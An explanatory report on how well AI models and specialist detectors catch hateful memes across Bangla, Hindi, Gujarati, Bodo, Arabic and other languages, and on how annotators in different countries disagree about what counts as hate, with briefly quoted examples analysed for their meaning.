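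### A competition in four languages

The broadest comparison so far is HASOC-Meme 2025, a competition that Ghosh and colleagues organised for memes in Bangla, Hindi, Gujarati and Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. Twenty teams took part. Native speakers labelled the memes for sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity, abuse and target.

| | Bangla | Hindi | Gujarati | Bodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training memes | 2,693 | 1,141 | 889 | 378 |
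| Share of these that are abusive | 27% | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| Test memes | 1,821 | 769 | 604 | 254 |
| Best macro-F1 | 0.6275 | 0.6570 | 0.6750 | 0.6312 |

The scores in the last row are averages of four F1 scores, which Ghosh and colleagues computed separately for sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity and abuse. A team could score only 0.50 on abuse and still average 0.625, almost as high as the winner in Bangla, if it scored 0.75 on vulgarity, 0.65 on sarcasm and 0.60 on sentiment. The leaderboards show only the average, so they don't show how well a team detected abuse. The average leaves out the target because, according to Tewari and colleagues, too many memes had no target and the assignments were often ambiguous.

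Abuse is also broader than hate here, since it includes derogatory content about any person or group. One abusive Bengali meme lists Lactobacillus, bees, yeast and "bham-panti", a distortion of *bampanthi* ("leftist"), as organisms that make food. The annotators labelled its target as political, so the meme would not be hateful under the English benchmark's definition. As with the Chinese puns, a literal translation would lose the insult.

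Another Bengali caption describes someone who, after a long search, finds the papers and sees that their grandfather's name was Dulal Chandra Mondal. It contains no insulting word, but the annotators labelled it abusive about religion. The name is typically Hindu, and the joke is probably about a Muslim who looks for proof of citizenship, a bitterly disputed subject in India since 2019, and discovers a Hindu ancestor. OCR and translation would both handle this caption well, but a model could still fail to identify whom it mocks.

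Hassan, Migaev and colleagues, a team at Huawei's research centre in Finland, won in Bangla, Hindi and Gujarati and came second in Bodo. They describe their system in *Bridging Modalities for Hate Speech Detection in Memes*. They first used a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to extract the text from each meme, translate it into English and describe the picture. Then they tried several methods:

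| Method | Bangla | Hindi | Gujarati | Bodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline: Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, few-shot | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned on picture and caption | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on caption only | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned on caption, translation and description | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
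| Best method for each label | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The last row is the system they submitted. For each of the 16 combinations of language and label, they picked the method that did best on memes held back from training. They also adjusted how readily the fine-tuned models predicted yes, so that the share of memes predicted to be abusive, for example, matched the share in the training data. This raises the score if the test memes have the same mixture, as they did here. On a real platform, where abuse may be much rarer or suddenly more common, the adjustment could make predictions worse.

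Hassan and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that combining picture and text helps. Their model that processed the pictures themselves did worse than the caption-only models in every language. Replacing the picture with a written description and adding the translation gained at most one point in three languages and lost one in Bodo. Another team found that adding picture features helped little in Hindi and gave poor results in Bodo, where the team submitted a caption-only model instead.

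Zero-shot Gemini did about as well in Bangla as the fine-tuned models, although Bangla had by far the most training data. It was about six points behind the best of them in Hindi and Gujarati. In Bodo, it scored only 0.46. The most likely reason is that Gemini had learned little Bodo, but inconsistent labels may also have lowered the score. Hassan and colleagues suspected inconsistent labelling because their models did worse on Bodo when trained on all four languages together. Training on Bodo alone raised their score to 0.57.

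Tewari and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the Bodo memes without giving it any examples. They report a macro-F1 of 0.50, well above the official baseline but well below the winner's 0.63. However, they give the same score for a model they had fine-tuned on Bodo captions, so it's unclear which model the score belongs to. They also describe the GPT-4o-mini test as text-only in one place and as using the images in another.

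Tewari and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored below the official baseline in Bangla and Hindi, even though the baseline had no training on these memes. They partly blame slang written in Latin letters. GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) were cheap, fast models rather than the strongest of their time, so current models may well do better on all four languages.

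## How many hateful Arabic memes do current models catch?

In July 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues published AHA-Memes, a set of 5,000 native Arabic memes with a hate label close to the English benchmark's, and tested models on 1,000 of them. Zero-shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 46% of the hateful memes and GPT-5 caught 28%. None of the South Asian results gives a clean figure for the share of hateful memes that a general model catches without training on similar ones.

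### From propaganda to hate

The first datasets of Arabic memes were labelled for propaganda. For *ArMeme*, Alam, Hasnat and colleagues (2024) collected about 129,000 images from Instagram, Facebook, Pinterest and Twitter. They removed duplicates and images without text, then had three people label a random sample of about 6,000. Agreement between the labellers was modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.53). The published dataset has 5,725 images, of which 1,388 are labelled as propaganda.

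Propaganda labels don't reliably show whether a meme is hateful. One meme in ArMeme plays on the Arabic words for "different" and "retarded", which differ only in the order of two letters. ArMeme labels it as not propaganda, but annotators looking for hate might well call it mockery of disabled people.

*Propaganda to Hate* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) added hate labels to about 3,000 of these memes. One person labelled the 606 test memes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, labelled the rest. The person called 25% of the test memes hateful, while Claude called only 10% of the training memes hateful. If the two sets were similar, Claude missed more than half the memes this person would have called hateful. In the test set, a third of the propaganda memes were hateful, compared with 23% of the others.

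*MAHED Shared Task* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) reused the same memes for a competition and added about 500 new ones for the final test. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025), which describes the winning entry, lists the same 2,143 training memes as the 2024 dataset. The winner reached a macro-F1 of 0.796, against 0.70 for the organisers' baseline. But the training labels came from language models, so the teams were partly training their detectors to reproduce other models' labels of what is hateful.

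*MemeIntel*, by Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, also reused ArMeme and added written explanations to its propaganda labels. Two newer datasets are labelled for something other than hate. AraHarMeme sorts memes into three classes of harmfulness, and *ArPoMeme* (2026) covers political ideology and polarisation.

| Dataset | Year | Arabic memes | Main label | Where the memes come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
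| ArMeme | 2024 | 5,725 | Propaganda | Social media |
| ArAIEval | 2024 | 3,062 | Propaganda | ArMeme |
| Propaganda to Hate | 2024 | About 3,060 | Hate | ArAIEval |
| MAHED | 2025 | 3,562 | Hate | Mostly the same as above |
| MemeXplain (from *MemeIntel*) | 2025 | 5,725 | Propaganda | ArMeme |
| AraHarMeme | 2026 | 5,313 | Harmfulness | Social media |
| ArPoMeme | 2026 | About 7,300 | Ideology, polarisation | Political memes |
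| AHA-Memes | 2026 | 5,000 | Hate | Social media |

Adding up the sizes would count some memes five times.

### How a model helped choose the memes

For AHA-Memes, Kmainasi and colleagues started with about 71,000 memes from the same four platforms. They looked for public groups and pages about public figures, politics and social commentary, where they expected to find hate. A random sample would still have contained few hateful memes, so they had Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, label all of the memes, then used its labels to pick 5,000 for people to judge.

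Of these, 1,850 (37%) were hateful. Gemini 3.1 Pro later labelled only 0.87% of the remaining 66,000 or so as hateful. The team describes its selection as representative, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures.

The preselection could have raised or lowered the scores. Gemma is less likely to have selected memes whose hate it didn't detect, such as those with an obscure local reference, and other models probably miss many of the same ones. If the test contains few such memes, it would overstate recall. But the harmless memes Gemma selected may look more hateful than most, which would cause more false alarms than on an ordinary feed. Kmainasi and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,000 memes Gemma had flagged, so the size of either effect is unknown.

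The Arabic here is probably mostly Egyptian. Gemini classed 86% of the remaining memes as Egyptian Arabic and 0.2% as Maghrebi, the dialects spoken from Libya to Morocco. If the 5,000 memes have a similar mix of dialects, the scores are weak evidence of how well models catch hateful Moroccan or Algerian memes.

### Seven kinds of attack

Three native speakers from an outside company labelled the memes, using guidelines in English and Arabic. The two versions differ slightly, in that the English one lists caste among the protected characteristics while the Arabic one lists sect and social class.

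The annotators also labelled each hateful meme with one or more types of attack: mocking, incitement, dehumanisation, slurs, contempt, claims of inferiority, and exclusion. They labelled the rest as humour, sarcasm or "other".

One meme, labelled as mocking, has Kuwaitis in 2020 saying that Egyptians are not their partners in the homeland and are there to serve them. The text then ends with "Kuwaitis in 1990:", so the rest of the joke has to be in the picture. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Egypt sent troops to the coalition that drove the Iraqis out. A viewer who doesn't know this can still see that the first half insults Egyptians, but will probably miss the insult to Kuwaitis.

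Annotators agreed very closely on which memes were hateful, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.91 between pairs. Given the share of hateful memes in the dataset, that means two annotators gave the same answer on about 96% of all memes. Agreement was lower for the Chinese dataset ToxiCN MM and the Bengali dataset BHM. Clear guidelines and several rounds of training may explain much of the difference. But Kmainasi and colleagues don't say which countries the annotators came from, and three people trained together can agree on the Kuwait meme even if viewers in Cairo and Kuwait City wouldn't.

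### What the models caught

Of the 1,000 test memes, 337 are hateful. The meme counts in the table are calculated from the accuracy and recall the paper gives for each model.

| Model | Hateful memes caught (of 337) | Recall | Other memes flagged (of 663) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 154 | 0.457 | 43 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 107 | 0.318 | 27 | 0.643 |
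| GPT-5, zero-shot | 95 | 0.282 | 17 | 0.628 |
| Fanar-2-Oryx, zero-shot | 52 | 0.154 | 15 | 0.535 |
| Gemini Flash, zero-shot | 35 | 0.104 | 4 | 0.499 |
| MARBERTv2, fine-tuned, caption only | 201 | 0.596 | 121 | 0.709 |
| MARBERTv2 and ViT, fine-tuned | 219 | 0.650 | 125 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 221 | 0.656 | 87 | 0.768 |

It's unclear whether the team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash or 3.5 Flash. Version 2.5 appears in the methods description, but 3.5 appears in the tables and the discussion of results, so 3.5 is more likely. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models may catch more.

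The zero-shot models rarely flagged memes as hateful. GPT-5 caught less than a third of the hateful ones, so flagging a third of all the memes at random would have caught more. But 85% of the memes GPT-5 flagged were hateful, compared with a third for random flagging.

The definition in the prompt doesn't explain this caution, because it was wider than the annotators' and also covered attacks on political and social groups. However, the prompt also told the models not to penalise a meme merely for being crude or political, which may have led them to flag fewer memes.

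Training a model on more Arabic doesn't guarantee higher recall either. Fanar, a model built for Arabic, caught half as many hateful memes as the general-purpose Qwen. A version of Qwen that reasons before it answers did even worse, with a recall of 0.077. The two Qwen versions presumably have similar knowledge of the Arab world, so the gap probably reflects how readily each labels a meme hateful.

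Fine-tuning on 3,500 memes doubled Qwen's recall and tripled its false alarms, from 27 to 87. Part of the change came from flagging more memes overall, but accuracy also rose from 74% to 80%, so the model got better at telling hateful memes from non-hateful ones. A few labelled examples in the prompt helped less than fine-tuning, and asking for reasons in Arabic changed little.

If 1% of the memes on a platform were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the fine-tuned Qwen would correctly flag about 66 of the 100 hateful memes in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 1,300 harmless ones. There might be fewer false alarms if ordinary harmless memes are easier to classify than the ones Gemma picked, but people would still have to check the flags.

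*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores from a competition on AHA-Memes with 16 final entries. The winning system averaged the estimates of 22 fine-tuned models, 18 of them based on Qwen3-VL. Its macro-F1 of 0.823 and accuracy of 84.6% imply that it caught about 82% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others. The comparison with 0.768 is inexact because the competition used only half of the original test memes and let teams train on 4,500 memes instead of 3,500. Still, with enough labelled memes, models can evidently catch far more hateful memes than they do zero-shot.

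### How much does the picture add?

MARBERTv2, a text model trained on Arabic that includes social media posts, scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 from the text alone, almost matching Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best image-only model scored 0.657. Adding an image encoder to MARBERTv2 raised its score by only two points, to 0.730.

The captions evidently reveal a lot about whether a meme is hateful, partly because of how the dataset was built. Unlike the Hateful Memes Challenge, AHA-Memes has no benign confounders, and it includes 341 memes with slurs. A text model can do well on those without relating the caption to the picture.

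The fine-tuned Qwen, which processed both the picture and the caption, beat MARBERTv2 by six points. That could be because it used the picture, or because it is a much larger and newer model. Fine-tuning Qwen on captions alone would have settled the question, but Kmainasi and colleagues didn't do this. In the competition, the winning team's vision-language models outscored its text models by eight points, but they also differed in size and type, so the cause is again unclear. Two other teams found that adding image features to a text model made it worse.

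Specializing in Arabic did help the text models. MARBERTv2 and two other Arabic models scored between 0.678 and 0.709, while two multilingual models given the same training on the memes scored 0.637 and 0.650.

### Naming the type of attack

If models could identify the type of attack, moderators could treat a call for violence more urgently than a stereotype about mothers-in-law, but none of the models did this well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best macro-F1, 0.340, followed by the fine-tuned Qwen with 0.334. Random guessing scored 0.125. The best system in the later competition reached 0.419.

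Rare types are one reason, because macro-F1 here gives equal weight to ten labels, including humour, sarcasm and "other". Exclusion counts for a tenth of the score, but only 17 memes in the whole dataset have this label, three of them in the test set. The annotators agreed fairly well on the types of attack (kappa of 0.75), so vague categories are unlikely to be the main problem.

Differences in the instructions may also have lowered the scores. Annotators could use "sarcasm" only for memes that weren't hateful, while the prompt told the models that a hateful meme could also be sarcastic. Gemini Flash labelled 869 of the 1,000 memes as sarcasm, compared with 333 for the annotators.

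Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the two questions inconsistently. It labelled 465 memes as mocking, which the prompt defined as ridiculing or belittling a target group, but only 197 as hateful when asked directly. It may also have applied "mocking" to jokes about individuals. Still, it seems to have detected hostility in many memes that it didn't label hateful, which matches the team's interpretation of its errors.

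### Would the same models do better in English?

The Arabic study has no matched English test, so it can't show whether the low recall it found reflects cultural bias. GPT-5 missed 72% of the hateful Arabic memes, while GPT-5.1 missed 17% of the hateful memes on the English benchmark in the study by Herrmann and colleagues. But GPT-5 also wrongly flagged less than 3% of the other memes, compared with 22% for GPT-5.1. The prompts, memes and models all differed, and a prompt that encourages flagging could account for much of the gap.

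Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, come closer to a fair comparison. They tested the same models with the same prompt on 3,701 English and 2,304 Arabic humorous memes, and the same seven people labelled both sets. Their label, "harmful", is wider than "hateful". They called harm explicit if it was obvious, for example because of profanity, and implicit if a viewer needed reasoning or cultural knowledge to notice it. The table shows recall:

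| Model | Explicit, English | Explicit, Arabic | Implicit, English | Implicit, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 47% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 47% | 45% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 69% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 44% | 11% | 23% |

All four models missed more of the explicit harm in Arabic than in English. For implicit harm, where cultural knowledge should matter most, the two GPT models did slightly worse in Arabic and the two Gemini models did better. Sharshar and colleagues counted an empty answer from Gemini as "harmful", so some of the Gemini models' correct answers may be refusals.

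The Arabic and English memes are also different. Explicit memes make up 56% of the harmful ones in Arabic but only 18% in English. The annotators judged each meme by the standards of its intended audience, so the Arabic "explicit" class may include jokes that would be considered mild in English. If so, a model that applied one standard to both languages would miss more of the explicit Arabic memes, even if it understood every word.

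GPT-5.2 did much better on plain-text jokes, catching 86% of the explicit harm in Arabic and 90% in English, so a poor grasp of Arabic is unlikely to explain why it missed half of the explicit Arabic memes. It may have had trouble reading Arabic text in images, but that would explain less of the low recall on AHA-Memes, because the models also received the extracted caption as text.

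## Do people in different countries agree on which memes are hateful, and whose judgement do models follow?

Sharshar and colleagues used different memes for Arabic and English, so their test can't show whose standards a model follows. Testing that requires people in several countries to label the same memes.

Multi3Hate labels each meme as hateful or not separately for the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Bui and colleagues translated the captions of its 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and a majority vote among each country's annotators decided that country's label. The collection leaves out wordplay, so countries should rarely disagree because a pun was lost in translation.

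### How often countries agree

On average, a pair of countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and India agreed least, on 67%. Americans called 51% of the memes hateful and Indians 60%, so they would have agreed on about half by chance. Their 67% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.34.

Although Indians were stricter overall, these figures imply that Americans called about 36 memes hateful that Indians cleared, while Indians called about 63 hateful that Americans cleared. The widest gap that Bui and colleagues report is between the United States and China on memes about LGBTQ+ people, where the two countries agreed on only 42% of labels. That figure is less precise than the others because it covers only some of the 300 memes.

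An earlier project found similar disagreement over text. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing collection that leans towards American content and gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. They found these using hateful keywords that residents had suggested. Five people from each of these four countries and five Americans labelled every post. All five countries agreed on 56% of the posts.

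| Share of items with the same label | Multi3Hate (memes) | CREHate (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Two random groups of annotators | 79% | 81% |
| Two countries, on average | 74% | 79% |
| The two countries that agreed least | 67% (US and India) | 74% (Singapore and South Africa) |

The row for random groups shows how often verdicts would match if nationality made no difference. For each post, Lee and colleagues pooled all 25 labels, drew two random groups of five, and compared their majority verdicts, repeating this 100,000 times. Australian and British verdicts matched more often than those of the random groups (84%), while Singaporean and South African verdicts matched much less often. The differences are far too large to be chance, so nationality, or something that goes with it, affects the verdicts.

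But random groups also disagree on about a fifth of the items, partly because a panel of five people is small. Suppose 60% of a country's population would call a meme hateful. A random panel of five has a 68% chance of reaching that verdict, so two panels from the same country would disagree 43% of the time. If 90% of the population would call it hateful, they would disagree less than 2% of the time. Many of the memes on which two countries differ may therefore also divide people within each country.

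### Not getting the joke, or not minding it

Bui and colleagues concluded from the answers of seven people with ties to both India and the United States that cultural factors could explain the low agreement between the two countries. The explanations are plausible, but seven people is a small sample, and anyone asked to explain a disagreement between two countries will probably think of a cultural reason, even where the disagreement arose because the vote was close in each country.

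Cultural factors can include both missing knowledge and different values. One post in CREHate jokes that trees in Harlem serve as free public transport. Readers need to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York to see that the joke likens Black people to monkeys. Annotators in the other four countries called the post hateful, but South African annotators did not. South Africans are familiar with racism against Black people, so the likeliest explanation is that the annotators didn't know about Harlem.

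Two members of the CREHate team read 400 of the 692 posts on which countries had disagreed and classified the probable reasons. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjective factors, such as the annotators' own opinions on divisive topics. Missing information was a smaller category, though it was more common among posts from outside the American collection. These explanations are educated guesses, since Lee and colleagues didn't ask the annotators, and the two readers at first agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.56).

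People often misunderstand foreign memes. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed 621 American memes to 63 Chinese participants, who picked the correct explanation from several options only 59% of the time. Americans were also bad at predicting what the Chinese participants would get wrong. The study was not about hate. It also used only memes that Americans considered culturally significant, so people in China probably understood more of the memes in Multi3Hate. Still, some of the Chinese labels in Multi3Hate may come from people who missed the point of the meme.

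### The models sided with the Americans

Bui and colleagues also tested five vision-language models zero-shot on the memes. In 42 of 50 combinations of model and test setting, the model's answers matched the American labels better than any other country's. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the memes in English, matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones. Models mostly still matched the American labels best when the meme and the prompt were in another country's main language.

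The gap between the American and Indian figures amounts to about 38 memes. The two countries' judgements differed on about 99 memes, so GPT-4o must have matched the American judgement on roughly 69 of these and the Indian judgement on roughly 30.

This looks like an American bias, but caution could produce a similar pattern. Americans called fewer memes hateful than Indians or Chinese people did, so a model that rarely flags anything will tend to match them better, whatever its values. Take a model that flags 45% of the memes. Even if every one of its flags is correct by a country's labels, it will miss the rest of the memes that the country calls hateful:

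| Labels from | Share labelled hateful | Best possible match |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 94% |
| India | 60% | 85% |
| China | 63% | 82% |

Caution can't be the whole explanation, though. If Indians had differed from Americans only in calling another 9% of the memes hateful, a model's match with the Indian labels could be at most nine points below its match with the American ones, whatever share of memes it flagged overall. GPT-4o's gap was nearly 13 points. Caution would account for as much as nine points only if the model flagged none of those extra memes. If it flagged 45% of them regardless of their content, caution would account for about one point.

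The models matched the Indian labels less well than the Chinese ones, which is further evidence that they judge like Americans, because the United States agreed with India less than with any other country. If the models were merely cautious, they should have matched the Chinese labels less well, since Chinese annotators were slightly stricter than Indian ones.

A different objection is that the memes came from the English-speaking internet, so American annotators probably understood them best. A model that also interpreted them correctly would tend to agree with the Americans even if it had no bias towards American values. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with memes from, say, India or China, translated into English.

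CREHate includes 600 posts from outside the United States, on which familiarity with the material should favour American annotators less than it does on American posts. GPT-4 still matched the American labels best, agreeing with them 78.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the Singaporean labels. The British labels were only 0.3 points behind the American ones, so GPT-4 followed the large English-speaking countries in general rather than the United States in particular.

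Singaporean annotators agreed with one another less than American ones did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, compared with 0.46), and inconsistent labels are harder to match. But a gap remained when Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five annotators from a country had agreed. GPT-4 matched 95% of those American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. When they told the model to judge whether a post was hateful in Singapore, its match with Singapore's labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%.

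Three of the five models in the study matched British labels best, rather than American ones, and GPT-3.5 matched the Singaporean labels (71.9%) slightly better than the American ones (70.6%). GPT-4 was the most accurate model for every country but also had the widest gap in accuracy between countries.

### Are newer models any different?

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Multi3Hate with models from 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a project to test AI safety across cultures, still cited the original result.

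*CALM* (2026), a newer study of text, describes a system based on the Chinese model Qwen3-32B and designed to take account of cultural cues. Like GPT-4, the system was most accurate on CREHate by American labels (85.3%) and least accurate by Singaporean ones (81.4%), but the gap was four points instead of six. An American developer can't explain this order, since Qwen comes from Alibaba. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that Chinese and American models were about equally good at interpreting American memes. This may be because developers in both countries train their models on much of the same English material.

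Wang and colleagues tested newer models on memes from six language communities and concluded that the models converge towards Western safety norms. Their design alone can't show this, because each meme has labels from only one community. If a model disagrees with the Arabic label of an Arabic meme, we don't know whether Americans would have agreed with the model.

*NormViz* (2026) covers social norms more broadly, with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. Vision-language models did worst on offensive behaviour and on non-Western cultures. This suggests that models are still biased towards Western cultures, though recognising a rude gesture in a photograph is a different task from recognising a hateful meme.

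A model might follow its own standard by default but be able to apply another on request. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) asked two small reasoning models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict how people from four groups of countries would judge texts. On CREHate, both models did better than a program that labels everything unsafe. On a larger dataset that covered all four groups, they did not consistently do better than that program. Two models fine-tuned on people's ratings also failed on the larger dataset, so at least for small models, more instructions or examples may not be enough to make them apply another group's standard.

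### Country as a stand-in for culture

All of these studies treat each country as one culture. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences within a country, but consider it a reasonable starting point. In their data, countries with more similar cultural norms, as measured by an established index, tended to agree more on what is hateful (a correlation of −0.66 between cultural distance and agreement). But five countries give only ten pairs, so this is suggestive at best.

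Differences between countries can also come from how annotators were recruited rather than from culture. Lee and colleagues recruited their American annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, their Singaporean ones on Tictag, and everyone else on Prolific, and these platforms attract different kinds of people. The United States and Singapore, the only countries with a platform to themselves, are also at opposite extremes of GPT-4's results, so the platforms may explain part of the gap between them.

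Larger studies of text find that judgements of offensiveness vary with where people live. *D3CODE* (2024) collected ratings of online comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries. A related study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), found that differences between world regions remained after accounting for age, gender and social status. Countries in the same region also differed, so a label such as "Asian" or "Western" would hide much of the variation.

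Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed eight such datasets, including D3CODE's and CREHate. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, and estimated that the zones explained about 5% of the variation in individual raters' strictness on average, and only about 1% for CREHate after accounting for demographics. Nearly all the variation was between raters from the same zone.

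Even with that result, people from different zones could disagree widely about particular posts, because the calculation only measures whether people from one zone are stricter overall. If Americans and Indians each called half of all memes hateful, but never the same half, they would disagree about every meme, yet the zones would explain none of the difference in strictness.

The team therefore also looked at individual items. They sorted countries into four groups using two scales from the survey, one for traditional versus secular values and one for survival versus self-expression. They then counted the items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In CREHate, there were 174 such posts out of 1,562, or 11%, and most other datasets had similar shares. These posts would have passed as safe if nobody from that group had been among the raters. When the team required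 more certainty, the share fell sharply, to about 3% overall.

A rater's country only weakly predicts how strict that person will be, but leaving a whole group of countries out of the panel can still change the labels of many posts. A developer who wants to know what Indians think of a meme has to ask Indians, and five won't be enough if opinion in India is divided.

### Should a detector follow the local majority?

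If models judge memes as Americans do, one remedy is to train them on labels from people in each country. Local people are more likely to understand the references, and it's hard to justify removing a joke in Mexico because Americans dislike it. A foreign standard can also damage political debate, as when Meta removed Turkish news posts that contained the phrase "servant of the British".

Hateful memes often target a local minority, and a majority vote gives that minority little say. One post in CREHate, collected from Singaporean sources, calls Malays "holier than thou" and their attitude sickening. Annotators in Australia and Britain labelled it as hate, while those in Singapore did not. About one in seven Singaporeans is Malay, so a random panel of five would have no Malay members nearly half the time and a Malay majority only about 2% of the time. Lee and colleagues balanced their annotators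 by gender but not by ethnicity, so the Singaporean label may mainly reflect what non-Malay Singaporeans think of the post.

People in Singapore may still have been right that the post is ordinary grumbling, since they know better than Australians how such remarks sound there. But the vote can't settle the matter, because people who understood the remark and found it harmless would vote the same way as people who share the prejudice.

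The problem is plainer in another CREHate post, which sends Uganda best wishes for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". According to Saakyan and colleagues, 11 of 15 raters from the secular countries that put self-expression first considered it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from the secular countries that put survival first. A detector that followed local majorities would protect gay people least where they face the most hostility. Given the 42% agreement between Americans and Chinese people on LGBTQ+ memes, a platform would often have to choose whether to follow local majorities.

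Letting the targeted group decide would avoid this, but if offence among believers were enough for removal, a detector would suppress criticism of churches and religious leaders. In one comment from the D3CODE data, somebody is disgusted with the Roman Catholic Church and asks how many more decades it will take to "wise up". None of the 8 raters from one group of countries found the comment offensive, but all 5 from a more traditional group did. Under the definition Kiela and colleagues used, the comment would probably not be hate, since it attacks an institution rather than people for their faith.

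It helps to separate what a meme means from whether that meaning counts as hate. Local people, including members of the group the meme may target, are the best source on its meaning. Whether that meaning breaks the rules should depend on a published definition that is the same everywhere, not on how many people in the country share the sentiment. For example, a Croatian can explain the tractor in the Knin cartoon, but the number of Croatians who find the cartoon funny shouldn't affect whether it counts as hate.

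In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, raters from different regions still differed significantly when researchers gave them a definition to apply. Much of the disagreement probably concerns borderline cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses an English dataset of text posts that annotators could label as hateful, offensive or normal, and finds that 43% of their disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive.

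A majority label gives the model no information about such disputes. In the same study, models were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on posts that annotators disagreed about than on posts they agreed about. A model trained to predict each annotator's answer separately did no better, with a gap of 28 points. Some gap is unavoidable, because a post that splits its annotators two to one has no label that everyone would accept. For such posts, accuracy mainly measures how well a model predicts the majority's answer.

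A platform could instead use software to find disputed posts and leave the decision to people who know the place and the group concerned. Saakyan and colleagues tried a version of this by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to distinguish D3CODE comments that only one group of countries found offensive from those that every group accepted. The model reached an F1 of 0.72, while labelling every comment as disputed would have scored 0.67. It could help reviewers decide what to look at first, but it could not replace a varied panel.

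## Does a model trained on memes in one language work on memes in another?

A detector fine-tuned on memes from one country learns that country's references and its annotators' judgements, so it unavoidably loses some accuracy on memes from elsewhere. Even a detector that reproduced every American label in Multi3Hate would match only 67% of the Indian labels on the same memes, and memes made in India would also contain references absent from its training data. The evidence supports the claim that detectors tend to do badly in languages far from their training language, whether or not that language is English. This differs slightly from researchers' frequent claim that detectors trained on Western benchmarks fail in other cultures.

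### Two specialist detectors in six languages

Wang and colleagues tested this on six existing meme datasets and kept each dataset's own labels. They presented the study at the Web Conference in April 2026.

| Language | Dataset | Memes | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Prop2Hate | 3,061 | 13% |
| Bengali | BHM | 6,852 | 37% |
| English | Part of the Hateful Memes Challenge | 5,029 | 36% |
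| German | GerMemeHate | 179 | 58% |
| Italian | DANKMEMES | 1,000 | 50% |
| Spanish | DIMEMEX | 2,263 | 17% (another 21% are "inappropriate") |

Prop2Hate is the Arabic dataset from *Propaganda to Hate*, and BHM is the Bengali dataset that counts mockery of celebrities and companies as hate. DIMEMEX contains Mexican memes, including some that express machismo or contempt for people of a lower social class. It is the only one of the six datasets with three labels.

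Wang and colleagues trained two specialist detectors. *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2022) introduced one of them, PromptHate, which puts text about the meme and a few labelled examples into a structured prompt. A language model learns to complete the prompt by classifying the meme as hateful or not, which lets it use information from its pretraining about the people and events in the meme.

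In *Comparing Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Cao, Hee and colleagues use a method called Pro-Cap. They first ask a vision-language model about details of the picture, such as the gender and race of the people in it. The answers become a caption, and a text-only classifier judges the meme from this caption and the meme's own words. Questions about race and gender suit the English benchmark, but they would not reveal that a Bengali meme mocks Ghotis.

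Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each detector on each dataset and tested it on all six languages. They compared these detectors with seven general vision-language models that had not been trained on the memes. They also varied the language of the prompt, added examples and translated the captions. The scores below are for zero-shot tests with English prompts and the original captions.

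### Close languages and distant ones

Wang and colleagues call the specialist detectors' results "feast or famine". The detectors did well when the training and test languages were close, as when a PromptHate model trained on Spanish memes was tested on Italian ones. When the languages were distant, their scores fell far below those of general models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The discussion doesn't single out the detectors trained on English, so it supports a claim about distance between languages better than one about Western benchmarks.

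The collapse may also be due mostly to language rather than culture. According to *Hateful Meme Detection*, Pro-Cap's captions worked well with BERT, a fairly simple text model whose standard version was trained on English text. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the detectors' text models with multilingual ones. If they didn't, the detectors could barely process an Arabic or Bengali caption, let alone understand its references.

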